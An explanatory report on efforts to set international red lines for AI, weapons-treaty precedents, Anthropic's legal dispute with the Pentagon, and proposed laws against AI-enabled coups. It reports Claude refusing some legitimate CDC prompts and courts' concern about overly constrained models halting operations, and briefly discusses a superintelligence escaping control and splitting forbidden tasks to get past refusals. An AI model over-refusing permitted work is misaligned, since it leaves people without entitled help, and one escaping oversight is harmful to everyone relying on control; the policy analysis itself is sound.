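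The organisers suggest enforcing the red lines through a treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems, and an international technical body modelled on the IAEA. By their deadline of the end of 2026, they hoped only for a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a joint statement by willing governments that would start work on a binding treaty.

### From Geneva to Manchester

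The campaign's best opportunity was the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The General Assembly had created the Dialogue for discussion, with no power to make rules.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made red lines one of four priorities in his opening speech, which the UN published as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. He used the term chiefly to mean that humans must make the decisions in justice, healthcare and policing, which is quite different from the campaign's concerns about self-replication and shutdown. He also proposed that companies pledge never to let their AI generate sexual images of children, and called for international law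 to ban "killer robots".

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes a split over principles in the speeches. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, but the joint statement from China and the Group of 77 developing countries did not mention human rights.

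Panellists at the session on human rights asked for red lines, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, but the co-chairs did not include them in their four areas of emerging agreement. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists those areas as AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and child protection, and the need for cooperation. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027 and has no mandate for a third session.

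In September, leaders at the General Assembly used stronger language. By 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a statement led by Finland and Norway. The signatories declared that AI must stay under human control and asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release. But they asked UN members only to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

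The United States and China did not sign, as The Hague Insider notes in *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026). The next day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries have signed the agreement to establish it.

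Britain then proposed a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that countries should agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and that Britain would seek the compact during its 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a better forum than a coalition without them, but its members work by consensus and their declarations are not legally binding.

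In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the campaign's deadline, governments had not agreed on red lines or begun to negotiate a general treaty on them. They had accepted several narrower or weaker texts.

| Text | Who has accepted it | What it legally requires |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics (2021) | UNESCO's 193 member states at the time | Nothing, though it opposes social scoring and mass surveillance |
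| US-China statement on nuclear weapons (2024) | Both presidents | Nothing, though it affirms human control over the decision to use them |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Countries that ratify it | Members must consider whether some uses need a ban, but may exempt national security |
| EU AI Act | The EU | Ten bans, with fines |
| Call for Control (September 2026) | 20 countries and the European Commission | Nothing |
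| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Not yet known |

The campaign cites the UNESCO recommendation as evidence that red lines on AI already exist. China accepted it and still uses AI for mass surveillance, so the recommendation is better evidence that governments readily endorse limits that nobody will enforce.

### A ban without inspectors

The campaign also cites weapons treaties, which are a fairer test because they created obligations. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The convention provides no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

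The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that formally looked after the treaty, but it was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian drug and vaccine institutes. Tens of thousands of people worked on agents such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime.

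In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the real cause, but no outsider had a right to inspect the site. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military cause of the Sverdlovsk deaths in 1992. The programme's very large workforce had kept most of it secret for some fifteen years, which gives reason to doubt that whistleblowers would expose a secret AI project run by a police state.

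Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later tried to add inspections. Negotiators worked on a protocol from 1995, and by spring 2001 their chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a complete text. It would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, and set up a permanent organisation to visit some of them at random and investigate suspected violations.

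The United States rejected the text in July 2001, which ended the talks. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss cheating, since the same fermenters can grow a vaccine or a weapon and a small stock is easy to destroy and regrow. They also thought visits would expose American biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets. Other governments also had objections, for instance to export controls on biological equipment.

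Both American arguments against inspections, that they would miss violations and expose trade secrets, also apply to AI. An inspector cannot tell what a rack of chips is computing by looking at it, and a developer's model weights may be worth more than any drug company's secrets. But the standard for inspections in the first argument was too high. Inspectors at Stepnogorsk, a Soviet anthrax plant presented as a civilian factory, might not have found anthrax, but they could have asked why it had bunkers for filling bombs.

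The Biological Weapons Convention had some success, but it worked best on governments that did not much want the weapons. No government now openly claims a right to biological weapons, and most have never tried to make them. The United States gave up its own in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield and it already had nuclear weapons.

### A ban with inspectors

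The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, created the inspectorate that the biological treaty lacks. This is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague. Its work has three parts:

1. A country that joins has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons and the plants that made them. It must also declare factories that handle chemicals on the treaty's lists. The strictest list includes sarin, which has almost no peaceful use, and the loosest includes phosgene, which plastics makers use in bulk.
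2. In routine inspections, OPCW staff check those declarations. They watch the destruction of weapons and visit factories to confirm that they make what their owners have declared.
3. If one member suspects another, it can demand a challenge inspection of any site in that country at short notice. The accused government cannot refuse, although it may cover up equipment and papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

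The Chemical Weapons Convention makes challenge inspections hard to block. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) explains that an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's elected 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The accused state has no vote, so it would need 31 other governments to vote against the inspection. Under MIRI's draft AI treaty, by contrast, the United States or China could block an inspection of itself without any other country's support.

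Even so, no government has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that asks for one may have to reveal what its intelligence agencies know, will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing, and can expect a request in return. The right to inspect may still deter some cheating, though nobody can measure how much.

Routine inspections achieved more, with OPCW staff overseeing the destruction of every declared chemical weapons stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in total according to the campaign. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline.

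Countries can declare less than they have, as Syria did. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but hid part of its programme. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018 on the town of Douma, where 43 people died. The treaty does not list chlorine, because industry and waterworks need it, but it bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon.

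A joint team from the UN and the OPCW named those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria until Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed its renewal in 2017. Other OPCW members got around the veto in 2018 by voting to let the organization assign blame itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. These measures established the facts but did not make the government give up what it had hidden. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW said it had information about more than 100 further sites that might have been involved in the chemical weapons program.

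Whether the chemical weapons ban counts as a success depends on the standard. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, place most arms control agreements between success and failure, and argue that even a partly successful one can reduce the suffering of civilians and soldiers. By that standard the chemical weapons ban is among the best, because the world has far fewer chemical weapons than in 1997 and a government that uses them has to deny it.

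### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The campaign's red line on lethal autonomous weapons is the one that diplomats have discussed longest. These weapons select and attack targets without a further human decision. Governments began discussing them in 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN framework for limiting particular weapons. Decisions under the Convention require consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, but a majority cannot override the Convention's consensus rule.

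On 21 November 2026, governments agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. They gave experts two years to draft a text but left open whether it would be legally binding. The Science Diplomat (2026) reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and that Russia also resisted binding rules. If the experts keep to their schedule, governments will have a text in late 2028, fifteen years after they took up the subject, but may still disagree about whether it should be legally binding.

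A binding treaty would require its members to change their own laws and military orders, and would give officers a clear reason to refuse an unlawful system. A nonbinding text could attract countries that would never sign a treaty, and it might still influence weapons designers. The laws of war already require every attack to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever weapon is used, and governments that oppose a ban also cite this requirement in their arguments. But those laws do not specify how much of the judgement a person must make.

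Autonomous weapons are harder to define than nerve agents. Many navies have guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, because no sailor could react in time, and few governments would give them up. An attack drone might be steered by a pilot over radio but carry software that picks a target if the enemy jams the signal. Such a drone might be legal until the link fails. It would look the same to an inspector whether the software was switched on or off, and an army could install the forbidden version overnight.

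Armies also want these weapons, which matters at least as much as the definition. CNAS (2022), an American defence think tank, compares the ban on permanently blinding lasers, which has worked remarkably well, with attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities, which failed. Governments adopted the laser ban in the same UN forum in 1995, when few armies depended on such lasers. Submarines and bombers could help win a war, and so could a drone that keeps working when the enemy jams its radio.

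Governments that want a treaty could leave the UN forum and write one without the major powers, as happened with anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The campaign cites the landmine treaty as proof that middle powers can make binding rules. But in 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. Three of them, Finland, Estonia and Latvia, signed the September statement on human control of AI.

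### Which AI limits resemble the successful bans

Four features seem to have helped the chemical weapons ban: a clear definition of what was banned, facilities that inspectors could visit, a weapon that armies could do without, and a permanent body to monitor compliance. The biological weapons ban lacked only the permanent body, although biological weapons factories are harder to tell from civilian ones. Some of the campaign's examples, and MIRI's limit on training, compare with these weapons as follows.

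| Limit | Clear object? | Can outsiders check? | What governments would give up | Permanent body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Yes, at plants and stockpiles | Little | OPCW |
| Biological weapons | Depends on purpose | Partly | Little | No inspectorate |
| Autonomous weapons | Disputed | Hardly, since software decides | A lot | None |
| AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Yes | No, since the systems are secret | Very little | None |
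| AI help with chemical or biological weapons | Fairly clear | Yes, by testing models | Little | OPCW, for chemicals only |
| Mass surveillance | Fairly clear | Cameras are visible, analysis is not | A lot, for some | None |
| Self-replication without approval | Fairly clear | Partly, by testing models | Little | None |
| Training above a compute limit | Yes | Yes, at large sites | Possibly a decisive advantage | None |

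Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions is the easiest limit to agree on, because no leader wants to hand that power to a machine. Nobody can verify compliance, but governments have little reason to cheat. Mass surveillance is harder to limit internationally, because a government that spies on its own citizens does not risk retaliation in kind, as it would if it gassed enemy soldiers. Other governments have little leverage over it, so protection has to come mostly from national courts and laws.

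AI help with chemical weapons is the most natural subject for a first red line, since a treaty and an inspectorate, the OPCW, already exist. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe an experiment in which a search for toxic molecules turned up 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many that the software predicted would be far deadlier. The OPCW published a report on AI in March 2026. However, *The World Has Arms Control Regimes But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, in Tech Policy Press, points out that the OPCW cannot make a private company in San Francisco hand over its safety tests. The United States could close that gap with a law requiring companies to share relevant results.

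AI training involves something measurable and takes place in large facilities, which gives negotiators more to work with than those who drafted the biological weapons treaty had. But a country that gives up the most capable AI may have no comparable substitute. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The United States could abandon biological and chemical weapons because it kept nuclear weapons.

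The three researchers also consider an international monopoly, where one shared institution would develop the technology for everyone. American officials proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring, but governments would give up some sovereignty, and the researchers think it is too soon to say which model would suit AI best. Trager also signed the Global Call, so caution about historical precedents need not lead to opposing the attempt to set red lines.

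A supporter of a training limit can answer that the precedents involve weapons their owners can control. Few governments seem to share Des Browne's view of superintelligence yet, but if leaders came to share it, a training limit would look more like the limit on nuclear launches.

### Where the comparison with weapons fails

A ban on AI models or their uses would be harder to verify than the ban on chemical weapons. Inspectors can watch a tonne of sarin burn and know that it is gone, but a government that deletes a model in front of them may have kept a copy. Chemical weapons also leave traces in soil and blood, so investigators could reconstruct the attacks in Syria. If an AI model is used for surveillance or manipulation, the only evidence may be in logs that the offender controls.

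AI also changes faster than chemical weapons did. More than four years passed between the signing of the chemical weapons treaty and its entry into force, and sarin became no easier to make during that time. If the computing needed to train a given model falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, it would fall about 1,300-fold over four years. By the time inspections began, a computing threshold would no longer mark the level of capability the negotiators had intended.

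Private companies, rather than armies, build the leading AI models. That could make a ban easier to enforce, because a government can fine or close a company in its territory, but it also gives the companies influence over the rules. The chemical industry helped design the inspections in the 1990s, while American drug companies lobbied against intrusive visits in 2001. AI companies might do either. According to Aguirre, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council in September 2026 for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that authorities can constrain how companies develop and release frontier AI, and that outsiders can verify and audit those constraints.

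The largest difference is how much cheating a ban can tolerate. Syria's violations were atrocities, but they did not put the rest of the world at risk, and the treaty survived them. A ban on AI-generated images of child abuse would likewise do a lot of good if it stopped 95% of them. But if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, a ban that stopped 95% of projects might only delay the disaster. The record of weapons treaties therefore supports red lines on uses of AI much more strongly than a ban on building superintelligence.

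### Acting without a new treaty

Some international lawyers think governments could act sooner by applying existing law. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) argues that red lines would create no new obligations, since human rights law already forbids intrusions on privacy or equality that a government cannot show to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, adds that treaties, custom and general legal principles bind states when they use AI, though it concedes that there are few ways to enforce them.

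During the Covid-19 pandemic, official talks on rules for cyberattacks had stalled, so Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and other experts began the Oxford Process. Participants hold a workshop, write a short list of the protections that existing law gives, and invite colleagues around the world to sign. More than 130 international lawyers signed the first two statements, on hospitals and vaccine research, according to Just Security. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* reports that the group plans to address AI. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (September 2026), Koh and Walton called for urgent legal efforts in response to the warnings from technology executives.

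A statement of this kind could help if, for example, an AI agent in an American data centre broke into a hospital network in Kenya and American officials knew about it but did nothing. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states. Kenya could rely on that rule without a treaty on AI. But it would have to prove what the officials knew, and some governments dispute that the rule covers cyber operations. Kenya might also find no court to hear the case, because the United States does not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

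The Security Council can impose obligations on every country. Its Resolution 1540 (2004) requires all governments to stop terrorists and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require governments to forbid AI services that help people make such weapons, and national laws would then bind the companies. Any of the five permanent members could veto it, but a resolution limited to terrorists' access to weapons would require much less of the United States and China than a general scheme to govern AI would.

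These methods work best for how people use AI, because existing law places few limits on building it. If a company trains a superintelligence in its own data centre and harms nobody until the system escapes, it has probably broken no rule of international law that a lawyer could cite before the escape.

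## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons

Governments have not agreed on international limits for surveillance or autonomous weapons, but a company can refuse to sell AI for those uses, as Anthropic did with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic's prohibitions were narrow and written into a contract rather than a law. The Pentagon responded by excluding Anthropic's models from military work, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using them.

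### The contract and the two refused uses

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using a special version, Claude Gov. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

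Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its public terms, allowing offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude would choose and attack targets by itself.

Anthropic had different reasons for the two limits. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency can buy people's location records from data brokers. Suppose it bought the records of a million Americans, and an analyst needed two hours to work out where each person lived, worshipped and went to political meetings. The job would take 1,000 analysts about a year, so the agency would probably not attempt it. An AI model might finish in days under the same law on buying records.

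Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. That objection would disappear if the technology improved enough, whereas better technology makes the surveillance problem worse. The surveillance limit also covered only Americans, so it was much narrower than the red line on mass surveillance that the Global Call suggests.

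### How the talks failed

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

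Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a danger to its systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

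Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, after he had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that does business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, his order stopped those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

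Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two different laws. Yet the next morning, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had led the talks and written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about new contract wording and said, "I think we are very close here." Within days of the designations, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

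### How a supplier can enforce its limits

A supplier has four main ways to enforce a limit on use, but they work much less well on the Pentagon's systems than on an ordinary commercial service.

| Method | Ordinary commercial service | Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Anthropic can look for breaches | Anthropic cannot see users' prompts and relies on the Pentagon to keep its word |
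| Refusals trained into the model | Work, though users can sometimes get around them | Also work, because they are part of the model |
| Monitoring | Software detects some harmful activity and can intervene | Software records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot see them and the software cannot intervene |
| Withdrawal of service | Anthropic can cut off a customer | Anthropic cannot shut down a delivered model, but can decline to supply the next one |

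The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it, and only they can monitor how people use it afterwards. Lin found that the two prohibitions were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

If a Pentagon office gave Claude the location records of a million Americans, Anthropic would probably find out only if an insider told someone. Anthropic could then sue, although much of the evidence would be secret, or stop supplying new models. Contract terms, monitoring and withdrawal all depend on the supplier knowing what the customer is doing, so secrecy makes all three fail at once, a common-cause failure.

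Trained refusals do not depend on that knowledge, but they are crude. A model asked to match names with addresses cannot easily tell whether the list is for payroll or surveillance, and a user can split a forbidden task into innocent-looking parts. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

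Trained refusals are the only limit a supplier can enforce on a system it cannot monitor, but they also give a military customer the best reason to distrust the product.

### Lin's ruling

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. One challenged the designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, because no other court could hear that challenge. The other, before Lin in San Francisco, challenged everything else, including the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252. Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August.

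The Pentagon's whole written case was a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that this was impossible, because a delivered model does not change and Anthropic has no access to it. The government offered no contrary evidence. It argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future model, but conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

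The remaining question was whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic. Michael had written that the risk grew when the company began behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that an openly stubborn supplier was not the kind of saboteur § 3252 describes.

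The breadth of the measures is the best evidence for Lin's conclusion. Fear of sabotage would be a reason to keep Claude out of weapons systems, but it does not explain interfering with a contractor's civilian business or imposing a ban at agencies with no role in national security. Lin struck down the § 3252 designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier.

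### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the § 4713 designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation, and on 25 September it upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk to national security.

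The majority's main concern was reliability. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

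Katsas recognised that the technology could also be misused. But the majority held that the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to "balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

The reliability concern is legitimate, since a soldier may die if software refuses an order at the wrong moment, but the evidence for it in this case is weaker than "ample support" suggests. The CDC's difficulties involved the commercial model, not Claude Gov. An Anthropic executive had reportedly asked a contractor about Claude's use in the overseas operation, but Lin found no sign that anyone at Anthropic tried to stop it, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical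 Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but this is also true of rival models.

### Why the rulings differ

The courts considered different measures under different laws, which explains part of the disagreement.

| | Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which dates from 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 act |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
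| Measures under review | A military designation, a government-wide ban and an order to contractors | A military designation |
| Why the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Came too late | Was adequate |
| Result | Struck down | Upheld |

They also drew opposite conclusions about the government's motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a large contract in 2025 even though the company had always publicly argued for limits on AI. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026, and acted only when Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term. The majority therefore thought the dispute was about a contract, not speech.

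Lin noted that over the same period, the two prohibitions had been in force for two years without worrying anyone at the Pentagon. Nobody there mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute had reached the press. The government also told her it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If so, signing the contract would not have removed the supposed risk, and Anthropic's refusal to sign cannot fully explain why the government called it one.

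The majority's account plausibly explains a decision to stop buying Claude, which a customer might well make after failed talks. It explains the wider ban much less well, but the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing that ban.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that § 4713 did not authorise the Pentagon's action, so she did not need to decide the speech question. At the hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" and had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", as Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

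The law's wording gives her reading some support. Section 4713 covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or control its use. Judges often assume that a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things like the items before it. On that view, "otherwise manipulate" means something underhand, so a restriction a supplier openly writes into its contract does not qualify. The majority can answer that Congress wrote "any person", so the supplier need not be an enemy, and that training a model to refuse tasks does manipulate how it works.

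If the majority is right, the law could cover a great many products. A drone maker whose software blocks flights near airports might count as a supply chain risk even if the manual explains the restriction. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) of new uncertainty for contractors. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

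### The position in December 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

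The government had appealed Lin's temporary order from March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The two rulings can stand together for now:

- The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own contracts and from subcontractors' work on them.
- Other federal agencies may use Claude.
- Military contractors may use Claude for business unrelated to the Pentagon.

Lin's ruling did not restore Anthropic's military business, because a designation under either law is enough to exclude the company. But the government has not consistently treated Anthropic as a threat. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

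### What rival companies accepted

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the action against Anthropic, ABC News reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Hegseth's January order required any new contract for AI services to allow every lawful use, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that its agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

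Whether those limits are as strong as Anthropic's depends on who interprets them. If a contract forbids only surveillance that is already illegal, it adds almost nothing to the law, and the Pentagon's lawyers decide what is illegal. If it also forbids some legal surveillance, it contains the kind of restriction the Pentagon refused to accept from Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" reportedly included in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He may be right, but he had an interest in criticizing a competitor that had just taken Anthropic's customer.

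Acting in a personal capacity, a group of OpenAI and Google employees who did not share their employers' position filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

Anthropic's refusal probably did not prevent the Pentagon from getting a capable model for surveillance or autonomous weapons. One supplier's limit works only if the other suppliers impose it too, or if the customer particularly needs that supplier's product. The same problem weakens a company's promise to pause training on its own.

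### Who should set the limits

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that backed the government in court, gives the best short statement of the Pentagon's case. In a response to Lin's ruling, AFPI argues that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who fights a war badly, but not Anthropic's chief executive.

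If a military headquarters used models from four companies with four sets of limits, its officers would have to remember which model they could use for which mission. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Nobody could do that during a ten-minute missile attack. Lin found no other evidence that Anthropic wanted a role in operational decisions, and Amodei wrote in February that the Pentagon makes military decisions, "not private companies".

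"Veto" is also a strong word for a refusal to sell, because the Pentagon had other suppliers, as Hegseth pointed out, and signed with one of them the same day. The word would fit better if only one company had a good enough model. A refusal would be most effective in that case, but the supplier's power over an elected government would also be hardest to defend.

Anthropic's motives were probably mixed. Its refusal put at risk a contract worth up to $200 million, and it estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars as it prepared to go public. A company that cared only about money would probably have signed. But a reputation for principle also attracts customers and staff, and Michael accused Anthropic of using the talks for publicity. The company had been willing to support offensive cyber operations and to drop most of its restrictions.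 It also abandoned its unilateral promise to pause training in the same month that it refused the Pentagon's terms. People who rely on a company's limits have no guarantee that its next chief executive or new shareholders will keep them.

The alternative, an "all lawful uses" clause, is also unsatisfactory because it lets the government decide whether its own conduct is lawful, often in secret and under laws that Congress wrote before such AI existed. People whom an agency has secretly profiled rarely learn enough to sue. For autonomous weapons, one of the main American safeguards is a directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Pentagon wrote and can change.

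Congress could settle the dispute by writing the limits into law, as several bills now propose. Elected legislators would then choose the limits, which would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used. A secret programme would still be as hard for a court to detect as for a supplier, but inspectors general and congressional committees, unlike Anthropic, can demand classified records.

Until Congress acts, a supplier's refusal can at least make a disagreement public while there is still time to debate it. But if the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a company that objects to one use of its product could lose all its military business, including work that nobody objected to. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that American companies now risk punishment for turning down Pentagon demands.

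## Proposed laws to protect democracy from uses of AI

Mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, the two uses that Anthropic refused to support, could also help a few people take and keep control of a country. American legislators and Anthropic's chief executive have proposed laws against this. Most are narrow prohibitions, and the government would have to enforce all of them against itself.

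### Soldiers, police and officials who can refuse

A ruler cannot cancel an election alone. Soldiers must control the streets, police must arrest the opposition, and officials must keep records and pay wages. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn the victims. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament, but enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down. When the Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office, it noted that soldiers and police had helped the lawmakers by carrying out their orders passively.

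Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this protection. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people.
2. AI could do more and more of their work, from flying armed drones to reading intercepted messages.
3. An AI system will obey whoever controls it, unless somebody has built it to do otherwise.
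4. A few people who control enough AI could therefore do what used to take thousands.

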